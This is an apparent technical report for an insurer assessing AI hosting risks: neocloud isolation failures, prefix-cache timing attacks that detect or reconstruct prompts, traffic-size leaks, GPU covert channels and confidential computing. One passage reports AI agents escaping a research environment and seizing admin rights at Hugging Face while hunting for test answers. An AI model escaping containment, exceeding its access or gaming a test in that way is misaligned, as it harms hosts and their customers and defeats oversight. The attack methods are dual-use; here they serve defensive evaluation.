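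### Whether bare metal solves the problem

Renting bare metal from a neocloud, as the leading AI laboratories do, would solve only part of the insurer's problem, though a salesperson might say it is safe. Because no other customer is on the server, a neighbour can't get in through a flaw in a container or hypervisor.

But tenants still use the same machine one after another. Some neoclouds have no automated way to set up a server from scratch, so they skip that step when a machine passes to a new customer. If nobody wipes the disks, the next tenant could get the insurer's logs. A program or account left behind by the previous tenant could also give that tenant access to the insurer's files. The network card and the firmware on the main circuit board need the same cleaning.

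Bare metal also leaves customers sharing the provider's networks. Nanos and colleagues found some management networks open to tenants, which might let one customer restart or wipe another's server. They also found storage servers that did not properly enforce which customer could open which volume. An insurer that kept its claims archive on such a system could expose it to other customers, even if no one else used the insurer's GPUs.

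On bare metal, the insurer would also take on new work. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* (2026) explains that the customer is then responsible for the operating system, the GPU drivers and the data. Cisco sells security products for this purpose, and the table that describes neoclouds' security as "minimal" also invites readers to contact Cisco, but the brief's division of duties is correct. If the insurer's own staff are slow to install updates, moving from a managed service to bare metal could make the claims file less safe.

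The AI laboratories rent bare metal, but they also limit what the neocloud's staff can do and insist on zero trust, meaning that no machine or user gets access merely for being on the right network. They rent whole clusters, so they probably share the GPU network with few other customers. An insurer that rents one server has that machine to itself but shares the network with many other customers, and it has much less bargaining power over how the neocloud runs the rest of its infrastructure.

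### How much weight the tests can bear

The 25 providers had given SemiAnalysis a cluster to test, so they were not a random sample. Providers that volunteer for a rating may be more confident than average, in which case the rest of the market could be worse. They may also be newer companies that need the publicity. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the ratings report that followed in September, tracked 323 providers, so the 25 tested for security were about 8% of the market by number.

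The article on security also gives few rates. It reports one case of running code across tenants among 25 providers, or 4%. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, with 95% confidence. The researchers did not fully investigate every flaw, so other providers may have been open to the same kind of attack. Because the article doesn't name the worst providers, buyers can't use it to avoid them.

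SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in alarming findings, because they attract readers and it sells subscriptions, market data and consulting alongside its ratings. Companies that sell remedies have been quick to agree. *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't*, by the network vendor Hedgehog, treats the findings as proof that server-level or container-level isolation can't hold on GPU infrastructure. That goes too far, since a virtual machine on the same server stopped the best-documented container escape.

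Even vCluster, the vendor whose software the provider had misconfigured, has a commercial interest in the matter. SemiAnalysis includes "vCluster or similar isolation" in its security criteria, and vCluster has told cloud operators that their ratings are coming up in sales conversations. But vCluster helped repair the system, so it had seen the errors firsthand.

*Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, spoke to "top" neoclouds that lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. He found only one he would trust with customers' work. Prior infers that it was Nebius, because Nebius has announced Databricks as a customer. Wendell gave no test results, but he had a strong reason to look carefully because Databricks was choosing where to send its own customers'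 data.

In the neoclouds' defence, every provider with a reported problem confirmed a fix in writing or let SemiAnalysis verify one, all within the firm's 90-day deadline. Within a week, one provider fixed a flaw that had exposed a national intelligence agency's information. But when some providers were slow or confrontational, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. The insurer should not count on the same response if it only emails the providers.

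The best neoclouds also appear to be much better than the worst. vCluster says that CoreWeave used to separate tenants with containers on shared servers, recognised the weakness years ago, and spent years building a replacement. CoreWeave now has SemiAnalysis's top rating, and Nebius received the same rating in September. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* cites the company's penetration tests, its separate networks for customers and its membership of programmes that give early warning of flaws. These are the company's own claims, but they address the right problems.

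In a 2026 conference talk, *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds*, Gladney argued that neoclouds' problems are basically ordinary cloud problems. The evidence supports this: nearly every failure that SemiAnalysis described has a known remedy, and most of the remedies are settings or updates.

### Hyperscalers and model platforms

Choosing a bigger or better-known host doesn't remove the risk. Wiz had already used container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, a platform for running models, and at DigitalOcean, a general cloud company. Wiz also cites its earlier research on isolation at Microsoft's Azure, IBM, Alibaba Cloud, SAP and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It concluded from all of this work that a host should never rely on containers alone to isolate customers.

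Hyperscalers can fall behind on updates too. Nanos and colleagues found that one Azure environment passed the version checks for its container software, but another had an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. An old driver is a much smaller failing than running code across tenants. Hyperscalers and neoclouds differ most clearly in how they look for flaws. Microsoft and Google pay outsiders six-figure sums for the most serious reports, whereas Together AI was the only neocloud SemiAnalysis knew of with a paid bug bounty programme.

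In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face showed what can happen after a boundary fails. The site automatically processes the datasets users upload. Starting on 9 July, AI agents uploaded files that made its servers reveal credentials and then run the agents' code. By 11 July, the agents had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters, and those clusters had no control that blocked containers with dangerous privileges. Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July.

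The agents were OpenAI models that had got out of a research environment and were looking for the answers to a test. They weren't looking for medical records, but an attacker with the same access could have looked for any data it wanted. The other tenant in the insurer's threat model therefore need not be a person or have a person's intentions.

Criminals have also attacked inference companies through their suppliers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. In the second, on 24 October, attackers who had broken into a cloud provider used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own workload. Customer data was affected, and the software company Notion stopped using Fireworks to serve models.

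Bot Mutiny's *Uber Says Its Drivers' Licenses Were Stolen From an AI Vendor* (2026) relays reports that Uber drivers' licences were among the stolen data. Notices in three American states listed about 7,870 people. Fireworks said it had found no impact on its inference product, so the stolen data may not have included live prompts. It is unclear whether the attackers crossed a boundary between tenants. An attacker who controls the provider may not need to, because the provider already has access through the layers beneath the tenants.

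In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) listed Fireworks and Lightning AI, another AI cloud company, among the victims of several weeks of breaches. They argued that neoclouds and inference providers had become targets. One reason is money, as Fireworks linked its attackers to a group that sells stolen access to models. Such a group may break in for the computing power and then find the claims files.

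### Shared and sovereign AI factories

Shared and sovereign AI factories often use the same components as neoclouds, including NVIDIA GPUs and Kubernetes. A factory that follows NVIDIA's reference design will also have BlueField cards. These factories could therefore have the flaws SemiAnalysis found, but its tests can't show how common the flaws are there.

The Munich factory uses software from the maker of vCluster. This isn't evidence of a mistake, since the vendor now urges cloud operators to give each tenant its own nodes and presumably gave Telekom the same advice. The insurer should still ask whether it would get its own nodes.

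A factory could reduce the number of malicious tenants by choosing customers it knows. Telekom knows the companies it serves in Munich, whereas some neoclouds rent machines to anyone with a credit card. But a criminal can still steal a respectable tenant's login, and some of the insurer's neighbours may be competitors that would like to know how many claims it handles. A sovereign factory that gives accounts to start-ups and university groups has more logins to protect, and some of those users will run code they downloaded from strangers.

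National control of a provider doesn't fix weak isolation between its customers. The provider whose monitoring key gave a view of every tenant had the kind of customers that a sovereign or shared factory wants: banks, telecoms companies and the country's own intelligence agency. The first dashboard that SemiAnalysis received showed another tenant's machine, even though a new customer might have taken that client list as a sign that someone had checked the security thoroughly.

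The insurer can test part of this isolation before it signs. It can ask the operator for two accounts and written permission, then have a specialist try to reach one account from the other over each network, the shared storage and the monitoring system. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the host is safe. If the operator refuses to allow the test, the insurer has to rely on the operator's word for every boundary.

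## Leaks through shared caches, timing and message sizes

Even if every boundary between customers holds, a host can still leak information about the insurer's claims file. The file affects how quickly the host replies and how large its encrypted messages are, and outsiders can measure both without breaking into anything. This is a side channel, a way to infer secret data from timing, size or other physical traces of a computation.

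### How a fast reply gives away a prompt

Prefix caching means reusing the KV cache of an earlier prompt that had the same opening. To find reusable blocks, the serving engine gives each one a hash, a short fingerprint of its content. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) sets out the usual rule, in which H is the hash function:

fingerprint of block *j* = H(fingerprint of block *j* − 1, tokens in block *j*)

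Two prompts therefore share every block before the first one that differs. The fingerprint doesn't identify the customer, so if a stranger sends the first 3,000 tokens of the claims file to the same server, the engine reuses the insurer's blocks instead of recomputing them. The stranger never sees the blocks, but the first token of the reply arrives sooner.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a host shares its cache between customers. The tester opens two accounts, sends a long random text from account A, then sends a text with the same opening from account B and times the first token. For comparison, account B also sends texts that nobody has sent before. Five trials of each might give these times in milliseconds:

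- New text: 419, 425, 428, 431, 437
- Opening already sent by account A: 377, 383, 386, 389, 395

The individual times are invented, but *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports these averages (428 and 386) for one host. If account A's requests made no difference, every ordering of the ten times would be equally likely. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten are fastest, so the chance that the five repeated openings would be the fastest is 1/252, or about 0.4%. The tester can be fairly confident that the accounts share a cache.

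Spying on a real customer is harder because the attacker's own probe puts the text in the cache. Every later probe will be fast whether or not the insurer ever sent the file, so only the first probe is useful. If reply times have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, a cut-off halfway between the average cached and uncached times would misjudge about 15% of single probes.

The attacker must also supply the text, and learns only whether someone sent it recently. An attacker who knows the insurer's standard form could test whether a particular claimant's name appears at the top. The password is much safer, because the attacker would have to match every token before it.

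### From detecting prompts to reconstructing them

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, ran this kind of test on 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so that no one else could have sent the same text, and limited each reply to one token. They collected 250 response times for prompts with a repeated opening and 250 for prompts without one, and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

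Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but it did this only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as OpenAI's documentation said. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

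The team could not extract an unknown prompt because it could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got around this by observing the order of replies instead of their speed. They attacked SGLang, a serving engine that could move a request up the queue if more of its opening was already in the cache. The attacker sends a batch of guesses for the victim's next token, and the right guess gets served early. The attacker then adds that token to the known text and repeats, using another language model to suggest likely tokens.

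On a 13-billion-parameter model, this attack recovered all or part of the private input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the surrounding template, and all or part of the prompt in 95% when the attacker knew nothing. Wu and colleagues needed only 60 requests to get a user's gender, age, weight and height from a health form. A claims form with fixed headings could be just as easy to attack. Rare words were much harder to recover. The attack had not found the first piece of a Turkish sentence after 1,200 requests, so it would probably not recover a random password either.

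These results came from a single GPU in a laboratory. On a public cloud, the attacker's guesses might go to a different server from the one that holds the victim's cache. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### What providers do in 2026

The largest providers no longer share these caches between customers who call them directly. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, but only by organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Fahey's direct tests in late 2025 also found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks.

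An employee may still be able to test whether a colleague has sent a particular prompt. To reduce this risk, an insurer that uses Anthropic's own API could give its claims and personnel departments separate workspaces. It could also leave caching off, since Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says customers turn it on in the request.

Routers can bring back cache sharing between customers. A router usually sends everyone's requests to the provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats them as one customer and lets them share a cache. Fahey found sharing between OpenRouter accounts at all three providers that had passed the direct test. It happened in 100% of measured cases at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key.

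Sun and colleagues repeated the investigation in the summer of 2026 without having to time responses, because many providers now report how many input tokens came from the cache. In their test, one account sends a text, a second account sends the same text, the first sends it again, and the second sends an unrelated text. A typical leak produced cached-token counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count shows the leak, the third shows that the cache was working, and the fourth shows that the host was not reporting hits for every request.

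Of the 28 closed models examined on OpenRouter, 12 showed leaks, and these carried about a third of the group's traffic. Only one model tested clearly negative. The other 15 had inconclusive results or were not tested, so the true number of leaking models could be higher.

A router can't always fix this by itself. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a router with more than 100 customers can't give each its own workspace within one organisation. The insurer can avoid the problem by using its own provider key or going to the provider directly.

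Stealing unknown text this way is still impractical. Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in a row through a real router, but they had planted the words and guessed each one from only four possibilities. They estimate that the same method would need 98,370 requests with a 2,048-word dictionary. The realistic danger is that someone who already has a document could confirm that a customer is using it.

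### The cost of separate caches

Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user. They expected this to keep much of the speed benefit because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. That was reasonable in 2024, but AI agents have made shared openings more common. A coding agent starts every request with thousands of tokens of public instructions, which are the same for all its users.

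Sun and colleagues modelled the cost using 5,713 requests placed after such public openings. Completely separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared one. Sharing only the public opening and separating everything after it added 1.7% to 2.5%, which seems small. However, the operator has to mark exactly where the public part ends, and a mistake would put private text in the shared part.

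The vLLM engine lets an operator separate customers by adding a different value to each customer's fingerprints, so that identical texts from different customers no longer match. None of the providers Sun and colleagues measured offered API customers an enforced version of this separation, which would benefit routers most.

Some proposed defenses preserve more cache sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) presents SafeKV, which tries to separate sensitive cache entries from those that are safe to share, so its protection depends on how well it classifies them. *Mirage* (2026) leaves even sensitive entries in the shared cache and disguises the timing of replies once it detects a pattern of probing. This should hinder an attacker who tries many continuations of a prompt, but it would probably not catch one who sends a known document once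 to check whether it is cached.

### What a network observer can learn

A network observer could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi. They only need to see the encrypted traffic and don't need an account with the host.

Many services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the letters in a message but not its length:

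size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If the summary contains the token "fracture" and then "of", the message carrying "fracture" is six bytes longer than the one carrying "of". In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct likely sentences from sequences of token lengths.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations.

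On a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing would get roughly half, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives this threshold as 98%, but only 12 models exceed 98% in its detailed results.) Scores for Google's and Amazon's own models were lower, at 71% to 84%.

McDonald and Bar Or then assumed that only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The sample is too small to support that projection. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or 0.026%. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms and at most 0.2 correct ones, so at most 7% of the alarms would be right. The researchers do warn that their figures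 are projections.

The insurer's case also differs from the experiment. An observer who knows the traffic comes from an insurer would want to tell a cancer claim from a claim for a broken leg, and nobody tested whether the method can separate such similar topics. But the classifiers improved with more data, and an observer could watch the insurer for months.

### Padding and its limits

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to Microsoft's blog post about the attack, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Azure add a field of random text, of varying length, to each streamed message. Mistral does much the same. Some other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

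Padding hides the length of each token but not the timing. In a test on GPT-4o mini running on Azure, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. With padding in place, Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. Its researchers' results give this some support, since GPT-4o on Azure scored 90.1% without padding, and about 99 in 100 alarms would have been false. But Claude 3 Haiku scored only slightly higher, at 91.2%, and was still projected to produce no false alarms if the observer accepted catching only 5% of the targets. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether an observer could use the attack.

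Other defences have larger drawbacks. McDonald and Bar Or simulated sending tokens in groups of five, which removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried but makes the text appear in bursts. They also tried adding fake messages at random moments, which keeps the stream smooth but makes the host send two to three times as much data.

Some leaks come from the way the host speeds up generation. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, so predictable text comes out in larger bursts. Schneier's research round-up, *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study in which observers used the pattern of bursts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy for each of four speculative methods. With more random output, accuracy for one of the methods fell to 24%, still above the 2% expected from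 guessing.

The insurer can remove most of this information by turning streaming off. The observer would then see only the total size of the answer and how long it took. A claims summary doesn't need to appear word by word, especially if the job runs overnight.

### GPUs split between tenants

A tenant that runs its own programs on a GPU can measure things that an API customer can't. When two tenants use the same GPU at the same time, their programs compete for its caches and memory circuits, and each tenant can detect when the other's programs slow down its own.

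In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) studied the circuits that fetch data from memory on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. They demonstrated three attacks, each of which requires its own conditions.

| Attack | What it achieved | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channel, in which two programs secretly communicate | Up to 44 megabits per second on an H100 | A program on each side, sharing the GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) |
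| Slowing a neighbour | A matrix multiplication ran up to 563 times slower on an H100 | A program sharing the same part of the GPU, also through MPS |
| Recovering an encryption key | A complete 128-bit key | Precise timings of an encryption program running on the GPU |

MPS lets programs from different processes run on one GPU at the same time. In the covert channel, the sender keeps a memory circuit busy to signal a 1 and leaves it idle to signal a 0, and the receiver reads these bits by timing its own memory accesses. At 44 megabits per second, the 24-kilobyte claims file would take about 4 milliseconds to send, and its 1.97-gigabyte KV cache would take about six minutes. But the attacker must already have a program inside the insurer's environment that can read the file, perhaps hidden in a software library. The channel matters mainly when the insurer has blocked that program from the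 network.

An attacker can slow a neighbour's job without such a foothold. If an entire job slowed down as much as the matrix multiplication did, a summary that normally takes five seconds would take 47 minutes. The key recovery is less relevant here because an inference server has little reason to encrypt data on the GPU. Han and Talbot did not try to recover a prompt.

An operator can prevent all the attacks that rely on MPS by never letting two tenants use a GPU at the same time. This leaves capacity idle when a small job occupies a whole GPU.

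### Tracking whose data is whose

Customers who share a serving engine also depend on its code to keep their data apart. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to make the engine always use the first customer's KV cache. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model, it greeted both as Alice.

GIFT is their system for preventing this kind of mix-up, and it does not trust the serving engine:

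1. The customer's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the customer's own key.
2. The engine queues and schedules the encrypted data without being able to read it.
3. A small, separate program called the monitor decrypts the data just before it goes to the GPU, and records which customer owns each section of GPU memory.
4. For each calculation, the monitor applies rules worked out in advance about where the data can flow. It stops any calculation that would mix two customers' private data.
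5. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it to the engine.

GIFT works because the engine mostly controls where data goes and rarely needs to read it. The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 for vLLM, so much less code has to be correct. In tests, GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 5%. A version that uses special hardware to protect against the operator as well reduced it by up to 10.7%.

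Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels. GIFT would stop the engine from sending Alice's data to Bob, but it is not designed to hide how long Alice's request took or how large her encrypted answer was. A host that adopted it would still need padding and separate caches.

### Which hosts are exposed

The table assumes that the host has not added defences beyond those described for it.

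| Host | Shared prefix cache | Sizes and timing of streamed answers | Shared GPU circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM provider API, called directly | Usually only within the customer's organisation or workspace | Exposed, though several providers add padding | Customers can't run their own GPU programs |
| The same API through a router | Often exposed to the router's other customers | Exposed | Customers can't run their own GPU programs |
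| Sovereign or shared AI factory | Exposed if several tenants use one engine with a common cache | Exposed | Exposed if tenants use the same GPU at once |
| Neocloud, bare metal | Not exposed to other tenants, since the tenant runs its own engine | Exposed | No other tenant on the GPUs |

A busy public API gives a cache attacker the most people to spy on, but the traffic also pushes old entries out of memory sooner. Wu and colleagues found that their attack worked better on a lightly loaded GPU, so a small shared factory may keep the insurer's entries for longer. A match there also reveals more. If the factory has only one insurer, a match on a claims form would identify the sender, while a match on a public API could come from any of thousands of customers.

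## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Separate caches and padding make it harder for strangers to learn about the claims file, but the operator can still read all of it. Confidential computing is the main attempt to prevent this. The operator runs the engine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the operator's own software cannot read. Customers can check this through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the code and firmware the machine has loaded.

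### Three parties that distrust one another

Suppose the maker of a closed model lets a telecoms company run it in a shared AI factory, and an insurer sends its claims files there. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the risks to each of the three. The telecoms company's administrators could copy the maker's weights. The telecoms company itself has to worry that software from the other parties might try to break out and take over the host. The insurer worries that the telecoms company will read its files while the model is processing them, or that the maker will misuse them.

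Confidential computing hides memory from the operator, so it protects the weights and the claims file from the operator's staff. It doesn't protect the operator from malicious software, and in one respect it makes that threat worse, because the operator can no longer look inside a tenant's machine to see what is running. NVIDIA's design deals with malicious software separately, by running each group of containers in its own small virtual machine.

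The risk that the model maker could gain access to the insurer's file is the hardest to remove, because the maker often writes the program that reads the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the data and protecting the model as separate goals, and a host may achieve either without the other.

### From the processor to the GPU

A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Recent server processors support confidential VMs through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that it generates and never exposes to software. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext, and the processor can detect attempts to tamper with it. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, but it can't read its data.

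A confidential VM protects the processor and its memory, but the model runs on a GPU. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the VM authenticates it and the two set up an encrypted session. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the VM encrypts the input tokens and copies the ciphertext into a buffer that the host can see, and how the GPU then retrieves and decrypts it. The commands that start each calculation are also encrypted in transit.

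Vendors are less clear about how data is protected inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only copies between the processor and GPU, commands, and traffic between GPUs. Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100, blocks outside access to GPU memory without encrypting it. This stops an administrator's software but would not stop someone who managed to probe the memory chips, though they are hard to reach because they sit in the same package as the GPU.

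Hopper also left the traffic between GPUs in plaintext. The insurer's uncompressed model is too big for one H100, so several GPUs have to share the work and may exchange intermediate results at every layer. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts this traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. An insurer with a large model should therefore ask which GPU generation the host uses.

### Measuring the code

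Hidden memory is no use to the insurer if the program inside it is copying prompts. The machine therefore measures its software as it starts, which means computing a hash of each component before running it. The hardware keeps the result in a register that software can't set directly and can only extend:

new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

Suppose the machine loads firmware, then an operating system, then a serving engine. If an administrator swaps in an engine that logs every prompt, the engine's fingerprint changes, and so does the final value. The altered engine can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to exactly that value. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the company's encrypted service measures the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference program, the policy on which containers may run, and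 the GPU's firmware and driver.

Attestation measurements do not necessarily identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a general loader that can run many models, and the weights arrive separately. A host could therefore pass attestation while serving a compressed model, unless the measured code also verifies a fingerprint of the weights.

When someone requests evidence, the processor signs a report with a key rooted in the chip, and the GPU produces its own report. The evidence includes the measurements and security settings, such as whether debugging is off. It must also include a random number that the requester has just sent. Otherwise, the host could replay an old report from before it changed the software.

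The operator could still mislead the insurer by forwarding a fresh, genuine report from a protected server and receiving the claims file on an ordinary one. To prevent this, the TEE generates an encryption key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and includes the public key in the signed evidence. The insurer encrypts the file with that public key, so only the machine described in the report can decrypt it.

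A verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, the list of fingerprints for approved software. Cohere supports two ways to do this:

- With AMD processors, a program on the customer's own network sends the random number and checks the evidence itself. It relies on an outside service only for the GPU, where NVIDIA compares the measurements with its own signed list.
- With Intel processors, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's program checks the token.

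Attestation through Intel adds a service that an intruder could break into, although the customer already depends on Intel for the processor. Intel also offers proof that the service itself ran unmodified code.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The same evidence can unlock a closed model. NVIDIA sets out the sequence:

1. Software inside the confidential VM contacts a key service outside it.
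2. The software collects the signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the key service.
3. The key service passes them to an attestation service.
4. The attestation service compares them with the reference values, and consults NVIDIA or Intel about their hardware where necessary.
5. If everything matches, the key service returns a token.
6. The software presents the token, and the key service sends the key to the weights into the confidential VM.
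7. The serving program decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The protection depends on who controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key service, in the model maker's account. An intruder who takes over the maker's administrator account there can edit the release rule and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. The maker can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, but it then has to write the code that checks attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. It could also put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. Their white paper says a report by RAND, an American policy institute, effectively requires this last option for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

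The insurer takes no part in any of these steps. They verify for the model maker that its weights are going to the right program, but they don't show the insurer who can read the claims file on its way to that program.

### The check before sending a prompt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver a prompt to a trusted execution environment (TEE). In one, the service provider decrypts the customer's prompt at its gateway and passes it on to the protected program. The provider can therefore read every prompt, including any claims files it contains. It could still truthfully advertise confidential computing, because the weights are safe and the model runs inside a TEE.

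In the other arrangement, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Cohere does this with a proxy, a small program that the insurer would run on its own network. The proxy fetches the TEE's public key with the evidence, checks both, and refuses to connect if either check fails. It then encrypts the claims file and sends it through Cohere's load balancer, which can route the request but can't read it. The summary comes back the same way.

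A delivery network or router could carry such a request without access to the diagnosis or password inside it. According to Miller, this is how a reseller can pass a customer's encrypted prompt to a protected machine. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the timing, message sizes and model name among the details that remain visible to anyone on the path.

Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere's verification happens once, when the machine starts, or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy runs the check before each session, and every response includes a certificate that an application can verify. The documentation's claim that the result reflects the environment's "current state" is too strong, because a new report can repeat old measurements of the code loaded at start-up. Those measurements may not change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the engine.

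### Who can inspect the approved code

Attestation can prove that a machine runs the approved program, but the program may still do something the insurer wouldn't approve of. NVIDIA says the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed programs, logging rules, network paths and a policy for releasing keys, though high-assurance deployments may still require a source review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, however, say all parties must be able to audit the source.

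Pattern Labs and Anthropic are right in the insurer's case. If the model maker writes both the program and the list of approved fingerprints, and nobody else can read the program, the insurer learns from a successful check only that the maker is running the program it chose. The insurer also can't block the program's outgoing traffic on someone else's network, as it could in its own data centre.

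Published source code is not enough to show what a host is running, because the compiled program might not match it. Someone who broke into the maker's build system could add code that copies prompts, and that code would not appear in the published source. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. An auditor can then compile the source, compute the program's measurements, and compare them with those in the hardware's report.

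Cohere describes its code as open source and reproducibly built. In September, Kerner reported that opening the full serving stack was still a plan, so the insurer should ask to see the repository and have someone rebuild the program. Some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud platform is closed, so customers can't inspect it, though attestation can establish which version the machine is running.

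Updates are another weak point. On AMD machines, Cohere's proxy downloads new lists of approved measurements and installs a list if its signature ties it to the official release process and a public log. If someone slipped a logging feature into an official release, the proxy would presumably accept it. Outsiders could find the change afterwards, but the claims files would already have been sent. Miller describes how auditors can use public logs to establish what ran on a given day.

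Phala's *Private Inference* offers a stricter option, in which the customer's software accepts only releases that the customer has listed. This gives the insurer time to have each release examined, but the insurer's service could stop whenever Phala installs a security fix that the insurer has not yet approved.

### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves out

NVIDIA publishes one threat model for confidential virtual machines and a nearly identical one for containers. The table applies them to the insurer's case.

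| What happens | Does the design stop it? |
|---|---|
| An administrator copies the machine's memory or attaches a debugging tool | Yes |
| A thief takes a disk that holds the encrypted model | Yes |
| An administrator looks for the model's key in the platform's usual store of secrets | Yes |
| The serving program writes prompts to a log | No |
| An intruder exploits a flaw in the serving program | No |
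| The model maker supplies a malicious program | No |
| Someone corrupts the service that checks reports or releases keys | No |
| Another customer or a network observer exploits a side channel | No |
| Someone attacks the hardware physically | No |
| The operator switches the machine off or blocks its network | No |

A TEE protects against two important threats, the operator's staff and anyone who has stolen an administrator's login. It also makes careless handling of memory less dangerous. The stray copies of prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues found would stay in encrypted memory, and so would a KV cache in the processor's memory. According to Cohere, the hardware destroys the memory keys when the environment shuts down, so the next tenant of the machine could not read what was left.

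A TEE does not protect against several faults found in ordinary hosting. The old version of vLLM that broadcast its internal traffic would still leak prompts from inside a TEE, because the program itself would send them out. Request logging also exposes prompts if the log goes to storage that the operator can read. If the measured settings include the logging option, the insurer can at least verify that logging is off.

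A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't hide how long a computation takes, so a shared prefix cache is still open to timing side-channel attacks. Cohere avoids this by giving each customer dedicated machines. Researchers have also extracted secrets from TEEs through physical attacks, which TEE threat models typically exclude.

Confidential computing leaves most threats to availability unchanged. The operator can still refuse to start the machine, and if the key service fails, a closed model won't start.

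### What it costs

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slowed a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each test on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells the technology and has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they also published unfavorable results. The table shows how much less work the server did with confidential computing on.

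| Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, serving software adapted for confidential computing | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, 256-token answers | About 14% |
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The paper's main finding is a performance loss of 1% to 3% for a well-configured system and 30% to 40% for a standard one. The higher range comes mainly from tests on one GPU, so the two ranges don't show the best and worst results for the same server. Single measurements also varied by about two percentage points. With eight GPUs and long answers, the loss was 1.1% in one run, 4.8% in another, and about 3% in repeated tests.

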